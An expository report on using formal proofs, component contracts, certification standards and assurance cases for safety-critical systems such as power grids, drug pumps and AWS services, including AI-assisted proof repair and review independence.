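| Whole grid | No failure removes more than 1,000 MW, and the batteries replace the lost power within two seconds | Frequency, starting at 50 Hz, stays at or above 49.5 Hz |

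The last guarantee follows because the frequency falls for at most two seconds, and so by at most 0.5 Hz. Each row depends only on the rows above it and on the stated limit on failures, so engineers can apply the rule from the top down. All the batteries run the same software, so a proof about one battery's ten states covers the whole fleet.

Contracts also reduce the work of verifying changes. Engineers can add a new battery design to the fleet if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. If an AI system redesigns the battery's controller every month, they have to redo only the controller's part of the proof.

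### When each part relies on the other

Real batteries disconnect when the frequency is too low. Suppose each battery is now guaranteed to deliver power only if the frequency stays above 49 Hz. This guarantee depends on the frequency, which itself depends on the batteries.

Both guarantees can fail together without anyone breaking a contract, because each applies only if the other holds. In a blackout, the batteries don't have to deliver power because the frequency is low, and the operator doesn't have to maintain the frequency because the batteries aren't delivering power.

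Circular reasoning becomes sound if each promise reaches slightly further into the future than the assumption behind it. Suppose a battery disconnects only after the frequency has been below 49 Hz for a tenth of a second. The contracts can then be:

- If the batteries have kept their promise up to some moment, the frequency has stayed above 49 Hz up to that moment.
- If the frequency has stayed above 49 Hz up to some moment, the batteries keep their promise for another tenth of a second.

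At the start, the batteries have met their guarantee, so the frequency is above 49 Hz. The batteries therefore meet their guarantee for the next tenth of a second, which keeps the frequency above 49 Hz for that long, and the same argument repeats indefinitely. The fixed step matters because if each step were half as long as the one before, the steps would add up to only two tenths of a second, and the proof would not cover any later time.

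Promises that depend on each other don't guarantee progress if they have no deadline. For example, most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. Suppose a station's operator promises to start it eventually if its line is live, and the grid operator promises to make the line live eventually if the station starts. After a blackout, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. Grid operators avoid this by paying a few stations to be able to start without outside power.

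### What contracts leave out

Contracts cover only the interactions that somebody thought to list. The battery contracts, for example, cover power and frequency but not voltage. If all the batteries on one long rural line deliver power at once, they can raise the local voltage enough to trip relays, which would cut the batteries off even though each had met its contract until then.

Spare units protect against independent failures, but they may not help when all the units share faulty software. Suppose an operator needs 1,000 batteries and buys 50 spares, and each battery has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 1,000 of the 1,050 batteries work is less than one in a billion billion. But if the software mishandles 29 February, all 1,050 can fail on the same day. A proof can rule out many coding errors, but if the specification is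 wrong, every copy will have the same mistake.

Operators could treat each supplier's software as a single element in the N−1 test. If five suppliers each provide 250 MW, the fleet can lose any one of them and still deliver 1,000 MW. This helps only if the suppliers make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that operators can't safely assume they will. That assumption would be even less safe if all five suppliers used the same AI model to write their software.

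Late messages are dangerous too. If a request takes four seconds to arrive instead of one, the frequency in the example falls to 48.75 Hz, low enough for relays to start disconnecting customers. Messages can also arrive out of order, and if "stop" arrives before "start", a battery may run until it is empty. Numbering the messages solves this, as long as the battery compares the numbers at the moment it acts, not earlier.

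Some assumptions are about people, for example, that an operator will reconnect a line within ten minutes. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds shows how badly these can fail. Others are about companies, such as the owners of private batteries. A grid operator usually can't inspect the software in those batteries, and owners who are paid for being available have a reason to promise too much. Surprise tests can catch some of these excessive promises.

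The grid also changes. If solar panels replace enough turbines to halve its inertia, the frequency falls to 49 Hz before the batteries respond. The grid's guarantee then fails even though every battery meets its contract. Software can monitor the inertia and call for faster reserves, but only if engineers have recorded the required inertia level as an assumption.

### How Amazon checks its cloud services

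Cloud computing is the nearest working example of a system this large, with thousands of interdependent components that engineers change constantly. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used formal specification and model checking since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). They began with TLA+, the specification language described earlier, and used it to check designs before writing the code.

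Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS now also uses P, a language that describes a system as a set of state machines exchanging messages. Engineers used P when AWS's storage service, S3, began to guarantee that anyone who reads a file after a change gets the new version. Model checking helped them remove several design bugs early in that project.

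The models have also made services faster, because engineers can check a risky shortcut before using it. For the Aurora database, engineers used a model to show that a distributed transaction could safely complete in one and a half network round trips instead of two. AWS uses full proof more sparingly, mainly at security boundaries such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the computer it runs on.

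Since a correct design can still have faulty code, AWS built PObserve, a tool that compares logs from running systems with the P model. PObserve can find only deviations that have already happened, so AWS also deliberately causes faults to see how its systems respond. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study which found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined came from mishandling nonfatal errors. Amazon ran 733 fault experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

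### The October 2025 outage

DynamoDB is an Amazon database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers had modelled its core replication protocol in TLA+, according to a 2022 Amazon paper quoted in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (Kuppe, 2025). On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed in AWS's Northern Virginia region because of a different component, the software that manages its DNS records. DNS translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to connect.

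AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how that software works. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before installing a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the current one. Afterwards, the Enactor deletes plans that are much older than the one it installed.

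One Enactor checked plan 110 (the plan numbers here are made up) and then got stuck waiting. Meanwhile, another installed plan 145. The slow Enactor then installed plan 110 over it, relying on its outdated check. The faster one was already cleaning up and deleted plan 110 as obsolete, even though it was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, and for almost three hours, customers and other AWS services had trouble connecting.

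The clean-up was safe only if no Enactor would ever install a plan that old, and the installation was safe only if the result of the earlier check was still true. An unusually long delay broke both assumptions. *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all the mechanisms involved, including the extra Enactors and the clean-up, were meant to make the service more reliable.

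Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, said in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that the team had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB, but not of the DNS software. After the outage, engineers built one in TLA+ with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q. It showed that the original design had been correct. The error came in later, as the code gradually departed from the design, so a model made at the beginning might not have prevented the outage.

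Q then compared the new model with the code that had been running and found the differences that caused the race. It also reported differences that were only simplifications in the model, so engineers still had to judge which ones mattered. They used the same comparison to check the repair, which they had installed in every region by 28 October. Howard noted that ordinary tests might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that caused the failure.

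A model can also miss the race if its steps are too large. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, asked ChatGPT to translate another researcher's model into TLA+. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one step, so nothing else could happen partway through and the race could not occur. The race appeared when receiving, applying and cleaning up became separate steps. A grid model in which a battery reads a command and acts on it in a single step could hide the same kind of error.

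People were also part of the system. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team responsible got hundreds of alarms, and engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The repair took longer because many of their tools relied on the Enactors. These had stopped working because the code that prepared for a rollback couldn't handle a missing plan.

### Failures that outlast their cause

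DynamoDB was working again by 2.40 am, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until 1.50 pm. AWS explains that its physical machines have to renew a lease with a management system every few minutes, and that these leases had been expiring during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed new leases that the attempts timed out. The retries added more work, and the system made no progress until engineers limited new requests and restarted some of its servers.

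Brooker and Desai describe metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the trigger is gone. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 600, and customers' software retries each failed request three times. A short stall makes requests time out, so the server gets up to 2,400 attempts a second. It can't keep up, so requests keep failing after the stall ends. To be sure of recovering, the server needs fewer than 250 new requests a second, well below its normal load.

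The server's contract might be to answer within a second if it gets at most 1,000 requests a second. That contract holds throughout the failure. To prove that the server recovers, engineers would also need a model of how customers retry. Brooker and Desai say that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual properties, "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens", and that AWS increasingly studies it by simulation. Grids have a similar problem after a blackout, when heaters and freezers switch on together. Operators reconnect customers in stages so that the extra demand doesn't cause another blackout.

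Automatic protection made the AWS outage worse. A health-checking program tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, treated them as faulty and removed working capacity. AWS has promised to limit how much capacity these checks can remove at once. The battery monitors described earlier could all disconnect at the same moment, so a similar limit would suit them.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

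Amazon's engineers could compare their model with the program it described, but a patient's body has no source code to compare a model with. Researchers therefore disagree about how far proof can extend beyond software.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three parts. A world model predicts what an AI system's actions will do, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or it may instead prove a limit on the probability of harm. The world model could be anything from a simulator trained on data to a set of equations derived from physics. The drug pump's proof already has this structure, with one differential equation as its world model.

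*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled", and that people can require AI systems to supply a safety proof for every action they recommend. It calls this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

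Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the biology in some of these proposals would take "like a thousand years of progress".

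Ammann (2025) argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof doesn't need a precise model, only one that includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. The drug pump's proof, for example, needs only a lower limit on how fast the patient clears the drug, not a simulation of the patient's cells. Ammann considers power grids a good fit for this approach and chatbots a poor one.

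Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, adds that engineers can often solve an easier problem. For example, they could prove that a DNA-making machine produces only sequences on an approved list, rather than predict which sequences would harm people. This is sound, but someone must still use biological judgement to decide which sequences to approve, just as someone must to set the insulin dose cap.

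### How rough a model can be

A model with ranges wide enough to include the true values may be too vague to prove anything useful. This happened with Giraud and colleagues' first bounds on generator output, and with Albustami and Taha's certificates when relay settings were slightly uncertain. The drug pump's constant-rate fallback likewise works only if patients clear the drug at fairly similar rates. Whether a proof is possible therefore depends more on how accurately engineers can measure a few quantities than on how complicated the body or grid is.

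Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so 99% confidence over a year requires an ε of about one in ten million. Demonstrating that by observation, with 95% confidence, would require running one controller for almost 300 years without a modelling error. The formula is correct, but confirming ε this way takes the same impractically long observation that made testing inadequate.

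They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because engineers can then check the assumptions. But an explicit assumption can still be false. For example, Spain had written rules for how power stations should control voltage, and several large stations didn't meet them.

A guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful with a monitor that checks them, as GlucOS does when it compares a patient's glucose with its prediction. A commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, is therefore mistaken to say that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The commenter also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration, which is a fair request. The ACAS X proofs cover real aircraft manoeuvres, but only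 for encounters lasting seconds or minutes, and Dickson already accepts that guarantees about rough models over short periods are possible.

Dickson's prediction about AI has been less accurate. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected little help with models and specifications before superintelligence. General AI models then improved faster than ARIA had expected. Specula has produced models of real software that match the software's recorded behaviour, and Amazon's engineers have used Q for similar work. These successes all involve software, which an AI system can read and run repeatedly.

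No AI model can deduce a relay setting that nobody recorded, or how quickly a particular patient's kidneys will fail. ARIA still lists how to formally model more kinds of systems as an open research question. For a grid, better measurements may help more than better provers, since Albustami and Taha's certificates depended on good voltage readings at every relay.

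## Getting the evidence accepted and keeping it valid after updates

A proof about an insulin pump or a grid controller has little practical effect until someone with authority accepts it. In *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) defines certification as an independent examination of whether developers did the verification properly. Examiners work from standards that mostly predate AI-written code and that differ in how much a proof counts toward certification.

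### Which tests a proof can replace

The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, and developers usually meet many of them by testing. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use proofs instead for some. RTCA published it in 2011 as *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, and that edition is still current. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) explains that the supplement applies only when formal results replace some testing. A team that proves its code and also runs all the usual tests doesn't need it.

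Testers normally check each requirement, then measure which parts of the code their tests ran, because code that no test reached may do something that no requirement covers. A proof doesn't run the code, so it provides no such measurement. Under DO-333, developers must instead show that they have justified every assumption behind each proof, that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where it should, and that the program contains no surplus code. These checks matter because the proof of the infusion pump's rate cap would still hold if the program also contained a forgotten service mode that erased the patient's dose history.

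Airbus and Dassault Aviation have met these extra objectives with a mixture of proof and review, according to Military Embedded Systems. Developers still have to test the compiled program on the real hardware. For these tests, they can compile the proof's contracts into the program so that it checks each one as it runs. If the compiler had mistranslated the code, a contract would very probably fail. The testers then repeat the tests without the contracts and confirm that the outputs are identical.

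### Qualifying the tool

A faulty verifier could approve a faulty program, so aviation regulators also want evidence about the tool. Another document, DO-330, sets five levels of tool qualification. A code generator for level A software needs the highest level because it can introduce errors into the aircraft's software. A verifier can only miss errors, so it needs one of the two lowest.

Even so, developers had rarely qualified formal tools when NASA commissioned trial qualifications between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* describes simulated qualifications of a model checker for Java and an abstract interpreter, and NASA published a similar exercise for Kind 2, another model checker. The documents are public, so later applicants can copy their structure.

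A language model would be much harder to qualify than a model checker. However, in a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency says that an AI tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). A proof assistant does this for proofs, so only it would need qualification. It doesn't do this for specifications, so if a language model also drafted the specification, people would have to check every line or the developers would have to qualify the model.

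Qualification also applies to a particular version of a tool. A manufacturer that had qualified Lean's checker in June 2026 would have had to decide in July whether the newly discovered bugs affected its proofs, and then qualify the repaired version.

### Industrial and medical software

Outside aviation, the standards are less specific about what a proof can replace.

| Standard | Credit for a proof | Tools | Independent review |
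|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (aircraft) | Can replace named kinds of test | Five qualification levels | Someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 level A objectives |
| IEC 61508 (industrial control) | One recommended technique among several | Three classes, according to the harm a tool's error could do | From a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4 |
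| IEC 62304 (medical software) | None specified; the manufacturer chooses its methods | The manufacturer lists and controls them | Mostly left to the regulator |

Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can combine proof with other techniques but has to persuade an assessor that the combination is adequate. IEC 62304 mainly concerns process, requiring the manufacturer to plan, carry out and record its verification. A pump maker could therefore offer a proof as evidence, but the standard has no clause specifying which tests the maker may drop.

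Under IEC 61508, the supplier of a reusable component should also provide a safety manual that lists the conditions under which the evidence for the component holds. Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, has written one. According to the abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026), the manual explains how to protect a safety function from corrupted memory, faulty inputs and other hazards. A safety manual serves the same purpose as an assume-guarantee contract, but in a form that an assessor can read.

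### What the FDA asks for

When a device controls a physiological measurement such as glucose, the patient becomes part of the control loop and clinicians are less involved in each decision. According to Lenz in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, this creates the new risks that prompted FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling. The agency added more examples of devices and risks after manufacturers commented on the draft (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*). The guidance is final but not binding. FDA has since added a note telling manufacturers to check the newer quality system rule, which took effect in February 2026.

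Insulin controllers also have a binding rule. In 2019 the FDA created a category for interoperable controllers, which work with pumps and sensors from other companies. The manufacturer must supply clinical data, state how accurate the sensor and pump have to be, and have a way to ensure that connected devices meet those limits. It must also keep treatment safe when a connection fails. Most of these requirements would translate easily into contracts between components, but a proof can't replace the clinical trial, only add to it, because the requirement for clinical data can't be written as a contract.

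A manufacturer can usually bring a new controller in this category to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is harder when the control method is unlike any that humans have designed, because the FDA can object that the method raises new questions of safety.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its controller every month can't wait for a full review each time. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), changes that follow the plan need no new marketing application, but other changes still do.

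The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024, adding a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A separate draft covers plans for all devices, including changes to packaging, materials and some software (Citeline, *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*). The FDA put that draft on its list of guidance to finalise in the 2026 fiscal year (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*).

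Proofs would fit these plans well. Suppose the maker of the drug pump wants to retrain its dosing network every month. The plan could allow any new network if the monitor and fallback stay the same, a checker accepts their proofs again, and the pump keeps simulated patients in range at least as often as before. The proof limits the harm a bad network can do, and the simulations test whether the new one treats patients well. The plan would not cover using the pump for children, because their bodies may not fit the model behind the proof.

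### European law

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (National Law Review). They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices (DLA Piper). Lawmakers delayed them partly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance would not be ready (Freshfields). They exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, but for medical devices they agreed only to reduce the overlap with existing law (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*).

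Under the Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system for a grid can assess its own product, but an outside body has to assess an insulin system that uses AI. This is because European device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class.

Many grid systems may not count as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the category doesn't cover every AI system in a listed sector. For electricity, it covers safety components, which the Act's preamble describes as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An AI system that detects overheating transformers would probably qualify, but one that dispatches power stations might not, even though its mistakes could cause a blackout.

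Ordinary code also likely falls outside the Act even if a language model wrote it, because the Act defines an AI system by how the finished system works. This is not certain, because the preamble excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons", and rules written by a language model don't fit that description.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, may do more to get proofs accepted. It exempts medical devices but covers most other products with software, including grid equipment. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the Act. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems as a way to establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality. In an abstract for the seL4 summit, Andronick reports that the drafters accepted it for all three,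 though the standard isn't final. Without this change, a company with a formally verified kernel would still have to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

Another abstract explains why regulators rarely go further and require proofs. They don't want to mandate a method that has too few tools and trained people, and companies don't invest in tools and training while nobody requires the method.

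### Aircraft that learn, and control rooms

EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third version of its technical guidance in June 2026. The rules cover systems that learn from fixed sets of data and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. They apply to AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In the United States, an SAE committee is still working on guidance for certifying machine learning on board aircraft.

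EASA puts systems that act with little or no human intervention in a higher category, which even aviation's draft rules don't yet cover. An insulin pump that doses a sleeping patient would belong in that category.

Grid software faces much less scrutiny before use. In North America, mandatory reliability standards set out what grid operators must be able to do, but nobody approves control-room software the way the FDA approves a pump. Since 2018, one standard has required a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. Operators must also assess the state of the network at least every 30 minutes. Both rules apply whether or not the software uses AI.

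### What an update does to a proof

A proof applies to one version of a program under one set of assumptions. Changing either can invalidate it, but rarely all of it.

| Update to a drug pump | Evidence to redo | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network behind the monitor | Tests of how well it treats patients | Proofs about the monitor and fallback |
| Rewrite the monitor to run faster | Proof that the code matches its model | Proof that the model keeps the patient safe |
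| Fit a less accurate sensor | The monitor's margin, and proofs that use it | The cap on the infusion rate |
| Change the processor | Machine-code proofs, timing and hardware tests | Most proofs about the source code |
| Treat children as well | The patient model and clinical evidence | Proofs that hold for any clearance rate |
| Upgrade the proof assistant | A recheck of every proof, with repairs if some fail | The pump's software |

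The seL4 project has the best record of how much work it takes to re-verify software after a change. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing operations took a day to design and write, and less than a quarter of a person-month to prove. Redesigning the scheduler took nine person-months of proof work, because the change broke some invariants and required a new one: that every program waiting in the queue is ready to run. Adding interrupts and memory management took between one and a half and two person-years.

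The amount of code that changes is therefore a poor guide to how much work an update will take. In a 2015 mailing-list post, Gerwin Klein called predicting that work "a bit of a black art". If an AI system redesigned a controller every month and each redesign took as much work as the seL4 scheduler, the redesigns would occupy nine specialists full time.

Proofs also need maintenance for reasons unrelated to the product, such as an update to the proof assistant. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that the seL4 proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million by 2021. The project checks them automatically whenever the code or the proofs change, and records which proof version fits which code version. A hospital would need the same kind of record to know whether a proof covers the software its pumps are running.

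Klein and colleagues point out that verification removes one common reason to change software, because verified code doesn't need fixes for implementation bugs.

### What AI changes about proof repair

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes repairing a proof after a central assumption became false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that other programs no longer need. It sorts objects by age and usually collects only the young ones. The original proof assumed that no old object ever points to a younger one, which is true if programs never change an object after creating it. The developers wanted to allow such changes, so the collector had to keep a list of pointers from old objects to young ones.

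OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposed the new invariant, that every such pointer is on the list. Wang judged that it was the right one, and Codex did most of the work of updating the proofs to use it. The repair took 12 days, with about 59 hours of agent activity and 415 prompts from its human supervisor.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on the eighth day. Two days later, Wang checked whether the specification of the C program supplied what the theorem assumed, and found that it still assumed no old object pointed to a younger one. The proof that the C code was correct therefore didn't cover the programs the update was for. Wang concludes that "the theorem statement is the artifact to defend".

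A pump could have the same problem. Suppose an update lets nurses give extra injections, but the specification still assumes that the patient gets the drug only from the pump. The repaired proof could pass even though it no longer applied to any patient who had an injection.

Proof repair without supervision was less reliable in early 2026. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark from seL4. At that rate, if an update broke 100 supporting theorems, people would have to prove about 22 of them before the main theorem held again. Newer models should do better, and unfinished proofs are at least easy to spot.

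A company could therefore approve updates automatically when the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions are unchanged, and require a human reviewer when any of them changes. Most monthly updates would probably need only the automatic check. Wang's collector would have needed a human reviewer, as would a pump with a new sensor.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

A frozen controller stays as it was when the regulator approved it, so the evidence still describes the software in use. But the system it controls may change, as a grid does when solar panels replace turbines. Freezing the software also leaves security holes unpatched.

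A controller that learns during use can adapt, but each change weakens the evidence from past operation. When a million pumps run identical software, all their operating hours count as evidence about one program, but if each pump learns from its own patient, the pumps soon run a million different programs, each supported only by its own few hours of operation.

A proof can avoid this problem if it covers everything the controller could learn. The monitor's proof does this because it assumes nothing about the network. A narrower kind of learning can also be safe. For example, the drug pump can safely keep re-estimating its patient's clearance if engineers can prove that no estimate is higher than the true rate.

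Both regulators allow for this. An FDA change plan can include updates that happen automatically or differ between devices. Under the AI Act, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the manufacturer defined it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Neither arrangement suits a controller whose maker can't describe how it will behave in the future.

### Joining the evidence into one argument

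No single proof covers the pump's software, its motor and the patient, so engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that divides a claim about safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The FDA has recommended assurance cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

For the drug pump, the main claim might be that the concentration never exceeds 10 mg per litre. A proof supports this claim on three conditions: the software is the version the proof covers, the motor never exceeds the commanded rate, and the patient clears at least 10% of the drug an hour. Release records support the first condition, laboratory tests the second, and clinical studies the third.

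Setting out the argument this way shows where it is weakest. Suppose the chance of an error in the proof is one in a million, the chance that the motor runs too fast is one in 100,000, and one patient in 1,000 clears the drug too slowly. The chance that at least one of these goes wrong is no more than their sum, about one in 990. Testing patients' kidneys before treatment could reduce that sum a great deal, while a perfect proof would barely change it.

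The company uses operating data to keep the case up to date. If data from pumps in use show that one patient in 200 clears the drug too slowly to meet a condition in the case, the evidence for that condition no longer holds, and the company has to revise the case even though nobody has changed the software.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly.

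### Who reviews the work when AI wrote all of it

An AI system can now write a controller, its proof and an assurance case that reads well. The proof is the easiest of the three to review independently, because a regulator can recheck it with a different proof checker.

The specification and the argument are harder to review, because a reviewer has to notice what is missing from them. If the AI model that wrote the code missed a hazard there, it may have missed the same hazard in the argument, and a second model may miss it too. A human reviewer who relies on an AI summary of the argument isn't very independent either.

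The standards define independence by people and organisations. DO-178C requires someone other than the developer, and IEC 61508 requires a separate organisation at its highest safety integrity level. Two companies could meet either rule while using the same AI model for all their work. Assessors should therefore also ask which models each side used and what information each model was given.

Reviewers can make some checks without relying on the manufacturer's AI system. They can list the hazards themselves before reading its argument, so that they don't repeat its omissions. They can run their own tests with seeded faults. They can also compare the few most important assumptions, such as the slowest clearance rate, with data from a source the manufacturer doesn't control.

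All of this takes up scarce experts' time, so regulators could ask manufacturers to keep the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions short enough for one person to read in a few days. The dose cap would easily meet that limit, but the Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, which would take longer to read.
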